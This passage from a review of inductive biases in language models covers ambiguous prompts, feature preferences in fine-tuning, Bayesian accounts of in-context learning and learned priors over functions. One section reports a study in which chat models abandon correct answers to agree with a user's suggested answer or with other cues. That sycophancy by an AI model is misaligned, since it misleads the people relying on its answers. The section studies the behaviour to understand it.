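Cacioli's nouns had three features, and the experimenter decided which one mattered. Ordinary text has far more features, and several often predict the same label by accident. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) describes a well-known case from the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another. In a popular training set, 90% of the sentence pairs with heavy word overlap were labeled "entailment". BERT, an early pretrained transformer, learned from these data to look for shared words, and then judged that "the lawyer followed the judge" implies "the judge followed the lawyer".

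Most experiments on such choices used models from 2018 to 2022, so their numbers describe those models and not current ones.

### Ambiguous examples in a prompt

Si and colleagues used four ordinary tasks: classifying the sentiment of reviews, detecting toxicity in online comments, judging whether one sentence entails another, and answering yes/no questions about a passage. They paired each task's usual label with alternatives such as text length, final punctuation or the presence of a certain word. With the sixteen-example prompts and 1,200 test items described in the first section, they measured how often the two versions of GPT-3 followed the usual label. The table gives the percentages.

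| Usual label against alternative | Base GPT-3 | Instruction-tuned GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment against final punctuation | 98.3 | 99.1 |
| Sentiment against topic (films or restaurants) | 56.1 | 92.4 |
| Toxicity against all alternatives (average) | 45.8 | 45.9 |
| Entailment against genre of the text | 11.5 | 65.9 |
| Entailment against shared words | 30.5 | 60.8 |
| Answer against the question's verb ("is" or "does") | 39.8 | 79.7 |

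Both models also used sentiment rather than length, capital letters or single words such as "food" on at least 92% of items in each comparison. Topic was the exception, since the base model used it about as often as sentiment. On sentence pairs, the base model tended to use genre and shared words, while the instruction-tuned model tended to use meaning.

The base model's low scores for entailment may not show a preference. Si and colleagues also ran prompts in which half the examples fitted entailment and contradicted the alternative. With genre as the alternative, the base model's score rose from 11.5% to 53.4%, which is about chance, and it was between 49% and 55% for the other alternatives. The model had apparently stopped using genre without starting to use entailment. A model cannot prefer a feature that it cannot detect, so the difference between the two versions is probably partly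 a difference in ability.

### Instructions, label words and explanations

Si and colleagues then tried to push the models towards one feature or the other. They put an instruction before the examples, or replaced the labels "0" and "1" with meaningful words such as "short" and "long", sometimes adding a brief question like "Length?". In another condition, they gave each example a template sentence that explained its label by the intended feature. They compared these methods with the prompts in which half the examples were disambiguating.

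On average across tasks, every method made the instruction-tuned model follow the alternative feature more often, from a baseline of 30.5%. Explanations added 34 percentage points, label words and instructions added 24 each, and disambiguating examples added 21. For the base model, label words, explanations and examples added 14 to 19 points, but instructions lowered the score by 2. One instruction had the opposite of its intended effect. When told to sort reviews by source, the base model followed topic on 22% of items, down from 44% without the instruction.

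These averages hide large differences between features. The next table shows how often the instruction-tuned model followed the alternative to sentiment, in per cent.

| Alternative to sentiment | No help | Label words | Instruction | Explanations | Disambiguating examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 8 | 99 | 99 | 74 | 99 |
| Length | 1 | 72 | 19 | 57 | 24 |
| Capital letters | 2 | 13 | 38 | 44 | 44 |
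| Final punctuation | 1 | 3 | 15 | 50 | 2 |

The punctuation row is the clearest case of a bias persisting despite contrary evidence. Eight of the sixteen examples contradicted sentiment, but the model still labelled 98% of the test reviews by sentiment. The 50% score with explanations doesn't necessarily mean that the model used punctuation half the time, since guessing would give the same score.

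Even a strong preference can sometimes be reversed. The model had favoured sentiment over topic on 92% of items, but each of three methods reversed this almost completely. Si and colleagues found that models were generally easier to steer towards features of meaning, such as genre, than towards length or word overlap, and they suspect that models have trouble recognising overlap. If the same is true of punctuation, the punctuation result reflects both a strong preference for sentiment and difficulty recognising punctuation, and the experiment can't separate the two.

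Researchers do not appear to have repeated this design on current models. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) comes close, using Qwen models with 30 and 235 billion parameters. It compares prompts containing two, four or eight ambiguous examples with prompts containing the same number of examples that identify the task. The models were more accurate on both tasks when the examples identified the task, and the gap generally widened as the number of examples grew. So these larger models do use disambiguating evidence in a prompt. But the paper measures accuracy on the intended task, so we can't tell which other rule the models adopted when the examples were ambiguous. According to *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* (2025), length bias has received little attention in in-context learning, although there is a large literature on it for fine-tuned models.

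### How much pretraining a preference for grammar takes

Nobody outside OpenAI could vary GPT-3's pretraining. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) varied the pretraining of RoBERTa, a transformer that learns by filling in hidden words from the text on both sides. They pretrained twelve models from scratch, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. They also included the public RoBERTa-base, which they estimate was pretrained on about 30 billion words.

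Their test set, MSGS (Mixed Signals Generalization Set), pairs four grammatical features with five surface features to make twenty ambiguous tasks. The grammatical features include whether a sentence has an adjective and whether its main verb ends in "-ing". The surface features include the sentence's length, whether it contains "the" and whether it is in title case. In an example from *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), "The big dog barked" has the label 1 and "A dog barked" has the label 0, so the label could mark the presence of an adjective or of "the".

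The score is the Matthews correlation between a model's predictions and the grammatical feature. It runs from −1, for a model that always follows the surface feature, to 1, for one that always follows the grammatical feature. If the test set is balanced and the model makes as many false positives as false negatives, the score equals twice the accuracy minus 1, so an accuracy of 0.75 gives a score of 0.5.

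Warstadt and colleagues took two precautions that the GPT-3 study lacked. They fine-tuned every model on each feature alone and dropped a model's results for any pair in which it failed to learn one of the features. They also wrote the training and test sentences from different templates, so that a model could not succeed by recognising a template. Nearly all the models passed the single-feature tests. The exceptions were pretrained on less than 100 million words and did badly on adjectives and on one grammatical construction.

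Yet on ambiguous data, all twelve models clearly leaned towards surface features. Only RoBERTa-base regularly preferred grammatical features, and even it often used the surface one. To measure the strength of each model's preference, Warstadt and colleagues replaced 10, 30 or 100 of the 10,000 training sentences (0.1%, 0.3% or 1%) with examples whose labels matched only the grammatical feature.

| Pretraining text | Preference on ambiguous data | Disambiguating examples at which grammar took over |
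|---|---|---|
| 1 million words | Surface | More than 100, if at all |
| 10 or 100 million words | Surface | Between 30 and 100 |
| 1 billion words | Surface | Between 10 and 30 |
| About 30 billion words | Mixed, with some lean to grammar | Few or none |

The models relied on some surface features more than others. Most of them relied on grammar rather than length even without any disambiguating examples, but it was very hard to stop models from relying on title case. RoBERTa-base usually didn't rely on the word "the", even when that word predicted the label perfectly.

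A few dozen contradicting sentences among 10,000 were enough to change which feature a fine-tuned model used, while eight contradicting examples among the sixteen in a prompt did not stop GPT-3 from labelling reviews by sentiment. The features and models differ, so these results don't directly compare fine-tuning with in-context learning. A plausible reason for the difference is that fine-tuning went through the data five times, and every contradicting sentence raised the loss on each pass until the model changed, whereas nothing in a prompt forces the model to fit the examples.

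The last row of the table comes from a single model, RoBERTa-base, which differs from the others in more than the amount of training text. It also learned from news, web pages and stories, while the others had only Wikipedia and self-published books. Warstadt and colleagues also used smaller networks for the smaller datasets to avoid overfitting. The trend from 1 million to 1 billion words is much better supported than the jump to 30 billion.

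### Later scores on the same test set

Warstadt and colleagues expected that even more pretraining could make the preference for grammar more consistent. The organisers of the BabyLM challenge, a competition to train models on about as much text as a child hears, later ran the test on larger models. Their paper, *Findings*, appeared in 2025, but its results date from 2023.

A fully fine-tuned Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters scored 0.26, only slightly above RoBERTa-base's 0.24, even though it was pretrained on about 2 trillion tokens, dozens of times more text. That much more pretraining was expected to produce a larger gain. ELC-BERT scored 0.47 after pretraining on only 100 million words. Its advantage may come from its architecture, in which each layer can draw on a weighted combination of all earlier layers, but its training also differed in other ways.

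These scores are not fully comparable with the original ones, because the organisers removed test items with rare words and competitors could adjust the fine-tuning settings. Also, a plain baseline with 100 million words of pretraining scored 0.13, whereas Warstadt and colleagues found a clear surface preference at that size. Comparing Llama 2 with RoBERTa-base within the challenge is safer, but it can't isolate the effect of the amount of pretraining text, because one is a left-to-right model, the other is a fill-in model, and they differ in almost every design choice.

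Hardly anyone has used the test set since. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) lists nine studies and competitions on how models learn syntax, and gives MSGS scores only for the 2023 challenge.

### Predicting the choice from ease of extraction

Lovering and colleagues asked whether one could predict a model's choice before fine-tuning it on ambiguous data. They distinguish a target feature t, which always determines the label, from a spurious feature s, which often occurs with t. One of their tasks is to tell whether a sentence uses "ever" correctly. "No student who was wrong ever resigned" is acceptable, but "The student who was not wrong ever resigned" is not, because the negation is in the wrong place. If every acceptable training sentence contains a negation and no unacceptable one does, a model can succeed by looking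 for "no" and "not". Sentences like the second example, which have s but not t, are evidence against that shortcut, and their share of the training set is called the evidence rate.

The hypothesis is that a model needs less of this evidence when t is easy to extract compared with s. To measure ease of extraction, Lovering and colleagues used description length, the number of bits it takes to transmit the feature's labels to someone who already has the sentences. The sender transmits the labels in blocks. For the first block of n₁ labels the receiver has nothing to go on, so each costs one bit. After each block, both sides train the same classifier on the labels sent so far, and a later label costs less the more probable the classifier makes it:

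MDL = n₁ + Σ −log₂ P(yᵢ | xᵢ, labels in earlier blocks)

Suppose there are 400 labels and the first 100 cost 100 bits. For an easy feature, the classifier might then give every remaining label a probability of 0.95. Each costs 0.074 bits, which brings the total to about 122. For a harder feature, it might manage only 0.6 on the next 100 labels and 0.8 on the last 200, and the total would be about 238 bits. Both classifiers may end up equally accurate, but the second needed more examples to get there. If s is the easy feature and t the hard one, the relative extractability of t is

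MDL(s) / MDL(t) = 122 / 238 ≈ 0.51

A value above 1 would mean that t is the easier of the two.

In a first experiment, small LSTMs trained from scratch classified sequences of ten numbers. The spurious feature was the presence of a 2. When the target was the presence of a 1, the ratio was a little above 1, and the networks learned to ignore the 2 at an evidence rate of 0.1%. When the target was whether the first and last numbers matched, the ratio was about 0.001, and the networks kept making errors even with a great deal of evidence. The second ratio is only a rough figure, because the classifiers overfitted the early blocks so badly that the description length for the matching target was nearly twice what plain guessing would give.

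For the main experiment, Lovering and colleagues built twenty pairs of features from three areas of English grammar and fine-tuned several pretrained models on each pair. They recorded the lowest evidence rate at which a model became almost perfect, then correlated it with the ratio. The rank correlations were −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2, so models needed less evidence when the target was relatively easy to extract. When the target was clearly the easier feature, models used it even though the training data did not favor it over the other feature.

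This result suggests another reading of the RoBERTa experiments. Warstadt and colleagues concluded that a model learns to represent grammatical features early in pretraining and learns to prefer them much later. But their single-feature tests measured final accuracy after training on thousands of examples. Further pretraining could keep making a feature easier to extract after that accuracy has reached its maximum, and this might be enough to explain the preference. The theory by Anguita and colleagues describes a similar effect in a much simpler network, where a feature that starts fine-tuning with larger weights can fit the data before the other feature does.

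Lovering and colleagues say that they have not shown causation. Their measure is also closer to the outcome than the word "extractability" suggests. They did not freeze the pretrained weights when training the classifiers, and for the language tasks they estimated MDL(t) from how fast a model learned to tell sentences with both features from sentences with s alone, which is the distinction it must later learn from the evidence. The correlations show that how fast a model learns each feature separately predicts which one it will use when they compete. This is useful for choosing training data, but it doesn't explain why pretraining made one feature faster to learn. As Si and colleagues note, it also doesn't carry over easily to prompts.

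Two newer papers study this problem in current fine-tuning methods. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) fine-tuned OLMo-2 models of 1 to 13 billion parameters on data in which a sentence's syntax correlated with its subject area. Syntax is the misleading feature there, so a preference for grammar over surface words, which MSGS counts as good, would be harmful. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) proposes using a plain-language description of the task as an extra training signal when the examples fit several rules. This is much like putting an instruction in a prompt, except that the description changes the model's weights.

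### What post-training adds

The two versions of GPT-3 differed in more than their instruction tuning. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*. They gave identical prompts to the base model and the post-trained chat model from each of five model families, all with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

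Every prompt was a multiple-choice question with a cue pointing to a wrong answer. In some, the user said "I think the answer is (C)". Others contained an irrelevant fact, worked examples with wrong answers, or a fabricated earlier reply in which the model had already committed to an answer. In one kind of prompt, similar to the design of Si and colleagues, the questions in the worked examples all ended with the word "squares", and this marker was paired with one answer letter.

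Gupta and colleagues kept only the questions that a model answered correctly without the cue. They counted a flip when the model switched to the answer the cue suggested, and a resisted case when it kept the correct answer. They compared the number of flips, and in four families the base model had at most 4% as many as the chat model. But the base models also answered far fewer questions correctly without the cue, which left fewer answers that could flip. The table therefore gives flips as a share of flips and resisted cases combined, calculated from the counts Gupta and colleagues report.

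| Family | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.3% | 47% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.6% | 32% |
| Mistral 7B | 6.6% | 50% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 7.6% | 65% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 54% | 24% |

On the "squares" prompts, the Llama base model never flipped in 750 cases, while the chat model flipped in 60% of its 1,430. Post-training may therefore make a model use more of what is in the prompt, whether that is an instruction or an accidental marker. It does not simply shift models from surface features to meaning, although the GPT-3 results on sentence pairs might suggest that.

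In Qwen, by contrast, the base model followed cues more often than the chat model did. Qwen's developers had used earlier chat models to filter the pretraining text and to write some of it. Gupta and colleagues suggest that this might have taught the base model chat-like habits, but they could not test it. If they are right, we can no longer assume that a base model is unaffected by post-training.

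For each kind of cue, they also averaged the networks' internal vectors at the last token over flipped cases and over resisted cases, and took the difference as a direction. They then scored cases from a held-out dataset by how far their vectors lay along this direction. In chat models, a random flipped case scored higher than a random resisted one with an average probability of 0.69 to 0.82, where chance is 0.5. Subtracting the direction while a chat model was answering restored 7 to 20% of the flipped answers, compared with less than 5% for a random direction, so the direction affects the answer.

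Base models almost never flip, so there are too few flipped cases to average. Gupta and colleagues therefore sorted the base model's vectors by what the chat model had done on the same prompts. They conclude that post-training strengthens the signal three- to fivefold. Leaving out Qwen, the signal for an explicit suggestion from the user rose from 0.20 above chance in base models to 0.33 in chat models, while the average for five other cues rose from 0.04 to 0.23. Pretraining alone apparently gives a model some internal record of a stated opinion, but little of the other cues. Using the chat model's choices to label the base model's vectors probably exaggerates the gap, though, because a model's own vectors should predict its choices better than another model's would.

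To find out when the change happens, Gupta and colleagues tested the released intermediate versions of OLMo 2. The flip rate among questions the model could answer rose from 5.3% to 57.7% with supervised fine-tuning, the first stage after pretraining. The internal signal was by then almost as strong as in the final model, so the later stages, including reinforcement learning, added little to it. The evidence on timing comes from one model lineage, and other developers' fine-tuning data may have a different effect.

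All these models had to answer with one letter and no written reasoning. In a pilot where models reasoned first, the direction was much weaker and largely unrelated to the one found here, so the figures may not apply to models that reason at length before answering.

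## Learning number rules from examples

A language model already has associations with words from pretraining, and an experimenter can rarely list every rule the model might have learned from them. Using numbers with meaningless labels reduces this problem. Confavreux and colleagues did this to compare in-context learning with fine-tuning on the same examples.

Each input is a pair of whole numbers from 0 to 99. The 10,000 possible pairs form a square grid, with the first number on the horizontal axis and the second on the vertical. A straight line at a chosen angle divides the grid into pairs labeled "Baz" and pairs labeled "Rud". Llama 3 8B received up to 200 examples per label, either in its prompt or through fine-tuning. Fine-tuning restarted from the original weights for each number of examples. Confavreux and colleagues then tested both the prompted and the fine-tuned models on the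 whole grid.

With the line at 30°, accuracy rose at a similar speed and reached a similar level with fine-tuning and prompting. The fine-tuned model was more confident, and the two models made different kinds of error. When the prompt held few examples, the prompted model tended to give a pair the same label as an example that shared one of its numbers, and so lay in the same row or column of the grid. This resembles the similarity-based generalisation described earlier. The prompted model's boundary also leaned towards the grid's diagonal, as if the task were to decide which number is larger.

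### Changing the angle of the boundary

Accuracy at a single angle is weak evidence of this leaning. Suppose the line passes through the middle of the grid and a model only compares the two numbers. It would be right on 100% of pairs at 45°, 89% at 30° or 60°, and 75% at 0° or 90°. At 30° it fails only in two thin wedges between the line and the diagonal. For example, the pair (80, 70) is above the line but below the diagonal.

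Varying the angle separates the two biases. At 0° only the second number matters and at 90° only the first, so extending labels along a row or a column helps. At 45°, the correct rule is to compare the two numbers. A learner without either bias should find all the angles about equally hard. Across 20 random sets of examples per angle, the prompted model did better at 0°, 45° and 90° than at the angles between them.

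Confavreux and colleagues also fitted a straight line to the model's answers. The line erred towards 45°, being too steep when the true angle was 30° and too shallow when it was 60°. The fine-tuned model also did better at the three favoured angles, but its boundary leaned less towards 45°. Fine-tuning apparently weakens the preference for comparing numbers without removing it.

The same row, column and diagonal patterns appeared in Qwen3 8B and in Gemma 3 with 12 and 27 billion parameters, although several of these newer models were less accurate than Llama 3. The patterns also appeared, more weakly, when adjectives ordered from "Abysmal" to "Amazing" replaced the numbers. Confavreux and colleagues suggest that the biases reflect general properties of language data more than any one model's architecture. That is plausible, but all of these models are transformers pretrained on large text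 collections, so we cannot tell from their similar results whether the biases come from the data or the architecture.

### Why alternating labels made the model ignore the numbers

As the first section mentioned, Llama 3 gave every query the first label when the labels in the prompt strictly alternated. Such a prompt is ambiguous because its labels fit both a rule about the numbers and the rule that "Baz" and "Rud" alternate. The last example always has the second label, so the alternation rule predicts the first label for every query.

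Any query from the other side of the line therefore distinguishes the two rules, and the model followed the alternating rule in all ten sets of examples, even for pairs that had the second label in the prompt. Longer repeating patterns, such as 12121221, had a smaller effect or none.

Pretraining probably explains this choice. Text contains many repeated sequences, and a model lowers its loss by continuing them. The induction circuits described earlier do something similar. A fine-tuned model receives only the test pair, so it has no sequence of labels to continue.

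### Representation collapse in fine-tuning

Confavreux and colleagues compared the two methods internally by computing the cosine similarity between the vectors at the last token of each query. This similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

In the early layers, the two methods produced similar patterns. By the middle layers, the fine-tuned model's vectors had formed the two label clusters described in the first section, which pointed in opposite directions. Researchers call this representation collapse. It did not occur at any layer of the prompted model, where pairs that appeared as examples in the prompt had noticeably similar vectors, whatever their labels. The prompted model thus retained some information about which pairs had appeared in the prompt, although this is irrelevant to the label.

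LoRA caused less collapse, but its representations still resembled those of full fine-tuning much more than those of in-context learning. Freezing the output matrix, which converts the last vector into token probabilities, did not prevent the collapse. The collapse grew with further training after accuracy stopped improving. Qwen3 8B showed the same contrast between the methods.

Confavreux and colleagues suggest that collapse might explain why fine-tuning sometimes generalises less well from few examples. Results on their task provide little support for this, because the two methods reached similar accuracy. The evidence is also correlational. Fine-tuning rewards a confident choice between two labels, which could push the vectors apart and separately weaken the preference for comparing numbers. A causal test would limit the collapse during fine-tuning, keep accuracy the same and check whether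 the boundary moved. Using LoRA alone would not be a sufficient test, because it also restricts the weight changes in other ways.

### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

One explanation for the diagonal boundary is that pretraining gives the model a prior, a set of expectations that the examples then revise. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) develops this idea into a theory. It assumes that every pretraining document has a hidden "concept", such as the format of a short biography, which gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer the concept from the text so far. It can do the same with a prompt that lists Albert Einstein as German and Mahatma Gandhi as Indian, and then complete "Marie Curie was" with "Polish".

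The prediction is an average over concepts, each weighted by its probability given the prompt:

p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) · p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

With a short list of concepts, the integral becomes a sum. For example, the list could contain two rules for labeling number pairs. The comparison rule gives "Baz" when the first number is larger, and the threshold rule gives "Baz" when the first number is at least 50. The prior probabilities are 0.8 for comparison and 0.2 for threshold, and each rule allows for 10% wrong labels. The query (60, 75) is "Rud" under comparison and "Baz" under threshold.

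| Examples in the prompt | Comparison | Threshold | Probability of "Baz" for (60, 75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| (80, 30) is Baz | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| The same, and (70, 90) is Baz | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| The same, and (55, 85) is Baz | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.86 |

The pair (80, 30) is "Baz" under both rules, so it leaves the weights unchanged. The pair (70, 90) contradicts the comparison rule, which gives its label a probability of 0.1. The weights become 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, and dividing each by their total of 0.26 gives 0.31 and 0.69. The prediction is 0.31 × 0.1 + 0.69 × 0.9 = 0.65.

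In this account, the prior is the inductive bias. While the examples are ambiguous, only the prior favours one rule over another. Each example that contradicts a rule then shifts the odds against it by a factor of nine, so if the prior odds favoured comparison by 1,000 to 1, four examples contradicting it would reverse them. A rule with a prior probability of zero would stay at zero whatever the examples, which is the exclusive bias described in the first section. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) points out that ordinary in-context learning offers no direct control over the balance between prior and examples, because pretraining on many tasks has already set it.

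The diagonal boundary only partly fits this account. A prior that favours comparison would explain why the effect was strong with few examples, but a small effect remained with 200 examples per label. At 30°, about 40 of those 400 examples should contradict comparison, which would leave that rule with almost no weight in a calculation like the one above. The remaining effect may arise because the learner computes the boundary imprecisely or isn't Bayesian in this simple sense.

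### What the theory assumes

Xie and colleagues prove that the weight of a wrong concept relative to the correct one approaches zero as the number of examples n grows. This relative weight is e^(n·r), where r is 1/n times the log of the ratio of the prompt's probability under the wrong concept to its probability under the correct one. If r is −0.5, the relative weight falls to about 0.00005 after 20 examples.

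Prompts don't look like pretraining text. A biography wouldn't jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", for example. The proof therefore requires each example to carry more information about the concept than these unnatural jumps obscure. It also assumes that the model has learned the pretraining distribution exactly, that the prompt's concept occurred in pretraining, and that the documents came from a hidden Markov model, which moves at random between hidden states and emits a token from each.

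To test the theory, Xie and colleagues pretrained small networks on about 10 million artificial tokens from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number of examples in the prompt and with their length. In-context learning failed when pretraining contained only one concept or when the prompt used a concept outside those five. These results agree with the theory. But reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points, whereas order makes no difference in the two-rule calculation.

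LSTMs learned Xie and colleagues' task better than transformers did. On the smallest vocabulary, an LSTM reached 95.8% accuracy and a transformer of about the same size 60.2%. Yet in the experiments by Chan, Santoro and colleagues, recurrent networks did no better than chance at in-context learning. The tasks may explain the difference, since Xie and colleagues' networks had to recognise one of five familiar concepts, while those of Chan, Santoro and colleagues had to use labels that were reassigned in each sequence.

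### Learning tasks that were not in pretraining

If in-context learning only selects among pretraining tasks, it should fail on new ones. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) examines when this happens. The researchers gave transformers up to sixteen noisy examples of a linear function with eight inputs, and the transformers had to predict its next value. Each sequence used one set of coefficients, and the researchers varied the number D of different sets in pretraining.

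They compared the transformers with two ideal predictors, which correspond to the memorising and generalising predictors of the earlier section. The memorising predictor averages the D pretraining tasks, weighting each by exp(−E/2σ²), where E is the task's total squared error on the examples and σ² is the noise variance. The generalising predictor has a bell-shaped prior over all possible coefficients. It is equivalent to ridge regression, a form of least squares that penalises large coefficients.

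The memorising predictor and ridge regression can give very different estimates, even with one input. Suppose pretraining contained only the slopes 1 and 3, the noise variance is 0.25, and every example in the prompt has x = 1 and y = 1.5. After one example, the memorising predictor estimates a slope of 1.04 and ridge regression estimates 1.20. After sixteen, the estimates are 1.00 and 1.48. With more examples, the memorising predictor puts more probability on a slope of 1, although a slope of 1.5 fits every example exactly.

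With up to about 64 pretraining tasks, the transformers behaved like the memorising predictor and did badly on new tasks. They became more like ridge regression as the number of tasks grew. Further training on the same tasks made a transformer more like the memorising predictor if the number of tasks was below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768. Above that threshold, it made the transformer more like ridge regression, even though memorising would have given a lower training loss. The transformer then solved new tasks about as well as ridge regression.

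The pretraining tasks alone cannot explain this preference, because the memorising predictor is the best possible one for them. The architecture or the training procedure must contribute. A smaller transformer had a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and penalising large weights also lowered it.

Raventós and colleagues call the behaviour above the threshold non-Bayesian because it is not optimal for a prior over the pretraining tasks. But ridge regression is optimal for a different prior, so Wurgaft and colleagues argue that one should ask under which assumptions in-context learning is Bayesian. They also dispute that more training at high diversity only brings a transformer closer to the generalising predictor, because their own transformers slowly moved towards memorising even with many tasks. But this evidence comes from a task based on drawing coloured balls from urns, so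 it doesn't directly refute a threshold for regression.

### Tests that work for any prior

A theory rules out very little if researchers can choose its prior after seeing the results. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) used a test that doesn't depend on which prior is chosen.

Suppose a Bayesian learner considers every probability of a 1 equally likely at first, then receives 30 ones and 20 zeros in random order. It predicts another 1 with probability 31/52, or 0.596. If it then generates the next value itself and treats the result as data, its prediction rises to 0.604 after a 1 and falls to 0.585 after a 0, but the average over both outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, is still 0.596. Every Bayesian learner that treats the order of the data as irrelevant has this property, called the martingale property, because its own guesses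 contain no new information.

Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and several GPT models. Given 50 zeros and ones, most models stayed within the expected range when generating 25 more values, but more of them drifted outside it when generating 100. With numbers from a bell curve, every model in the main comparison except GPT-3.5 violated the property. The uncertainty of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 also shrank more slowly with additional data than a Bayesian learner's would.

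Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. Their result is strongest against the simple version of the theory, which treats the examples as interchangeable. A Bayesian learner that allows that order may be informative need not have the martingale property, and the experiment with alternating labels shows that order can greatly affect a language model's predictions. Falck and colleagues acknowledge that small errors accumulate when a model generates a long sequence. All these models date from before 2025.

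Later work has found similar departures in networks designed for this kind of inference. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (2026) examined transformers trained to choose repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. With unlimited data and a sufficiently expressive network, they should in theory sample from the correct Bayesian probabilities, but they consistently violated both the martingale property and the requirement that only certain summaries of the data affect the choice. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) proposes a way to stabilise a language model's predictions so that they regain the martingale property.

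Bayesian inference can still serve as a benchmark. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) splits a model's expected squared error into two parts:

error = gap from the Bayesian predictor + remaining uncertainty

The remaining uncertainty doesn't depend on the model and shrinks as examples accumulate. The equation holds for a gap of any size, so it is compatible with the violations.

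### Which prior fits a model's predictions

Akata and colleagues' method for finding a model's prior does not require the model to be exactly Bayesian. Each of their Gaussian processes is a prior over functions. A formula called the kernel determines how smooth these functions are by using the distance d between two inputs to set how strongly a function's values at those inputs are correlated.

With a length scale of 1, the Matérn ½ kernel, used for rough functions, gives a correlation of exp(−d) between function values a distance d apart. The squared exponential kernel, used for smooth functions, gives exp(−d²/2). At a distance of 0.1, the correlations are 0.905 and 0.995, so a rough function can change noticeably over a short distance while a smooth one hardly changes. With a longer length scale, the correlation falls more slowly with distance.

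The prompt contained up to 49 pairs of x and y, followed by a new x. As the examples accumulated, the errors of Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters generally approached those of regression with the correct Gaussian process. Their errors were well below the expected error of copying the y of the nearest example x, so the models did more than retrieve examples. Among the Llama models, only the one with 70 billion parameters beat this copying rule, and it did so only sometimes.

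To compare priors, Akata and colleagues gave each Gaussian process the same examples as the language model. The process then predicts the next value with some mean and some variance v. If the language model's answer differs from that mean by r, its log-likelihood under the prior is

log p = −½ [ln(2πv) + r²/v]

For functions of one variable, the apparent preference for roughness described in the first section held even when the functions were smooth. People, by contrast, tend to expect smooth functions.

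The rough prior's wider predictions can produce such a preference by themselves. Suppose an answer differs from both means by 0.3, and the variance is 0.01 under the smooth prior and 0.09 under the rough one. The formula then gives a score of −3.1 for the smooth prior and −0.2 for the rough one, which favours the rough prior.

Akata and colleagues corrected for this by adding the same extra variance to every kernel's predictions, with the amount estimated from the observed differences. If the added variance were 0.09 in this example, the scores would become −0.22 for the smooth prior and −0.31 for the rough one, reversing their order. With the correction, the language models' answers were more likely under smoother kernels in some cases, but a preference for short length scales remained. There is therefore only weak evidence that models expect jagged functions, and somewhat better evidence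 that they expect functions to vary over short distances.

For functions of three or four variables, the smooth kernel had the best uncorrected scores. Akata and colleagues interpret this as a prior that adapts to the number of variables, but the width of the predictions could also explain it. With four variables, the 8-billion-parameter model's answers averaged about −0.88 under the roughest kernel and −0.75 under the smoothest. Before any data, every kernel's predictions have a variance fixed at 1, and an answer exactly at the mean of such a prediction would score −0.92. The model's scores are so close to this that they probably reflect slight differences in width more than the model's answers.

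### Shifting the prior by further training

Akata and colleagues then trained the Qwen3 models further on smooth functions with a length scale of 8, the kind under which the models' answers had been least likely. They used supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, both with a form of LoRA. The table gives the average log-likelihood of the models' answers under that smooth prior after 2,000 training steps. Higher (less negative) values are better.

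| Model and test functions | Before | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, smooth functions | −6,390 | −3,830 | −3,990 |
| 8B, rough functions | −5,030 | −5,980 | −3,780 |
| 14B, smooth functions | −3,500 | −3,690 | −3,320 |
| 14B, rough functions | −3,310 | −5,750 | −3,220 |

Reinforcement learning raised the score in every row. Supervised fine-tuning raised it only for the smaller model on smooth functions and lowered it for both models on rough ones. Akata and colleagues see this as some evidence that supervised fine-tuning adapted the models to the particular functions they were trained on, while reinforcement learning taught them something more general.

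A score can rise because a model has become more accurate, even if its prior hasn't changed. Both methods made the models more accurate, and in Llama 3.1 8B both made the answers more likely under every kernel, which Akata and colleagues attribute to less noise. In Qwen3, the gains were generally larger under smoother kernels. A shift in its prior could explain this pattern, but under the formula, so could better accuracy alone. In the example above, halving the difference from 0.3 to 0.15 would raise the score by 3.4 under the smooth prior and by 0.4 under the rough one.

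## Learning an artificial grammar in the prompt or in the weights

Prompting and fine-tuning reached similar accuracy on number pairs. In other experiments, one method clearly outperformed the other, but it was not always the same one. Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers set up the comparison.

### Why earlier comparisons disagreed

Several early studies concluded that in-context learning generalizes better to unfamiliar test items than fine-tuning does. Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, noted that most of these studies had prompted a very large model, such as GPT-3 (175 billion parameters), and fine-tuned a much smaller one, such as RoBERTa-large (350 million), so the difference in size alone could explain the result.

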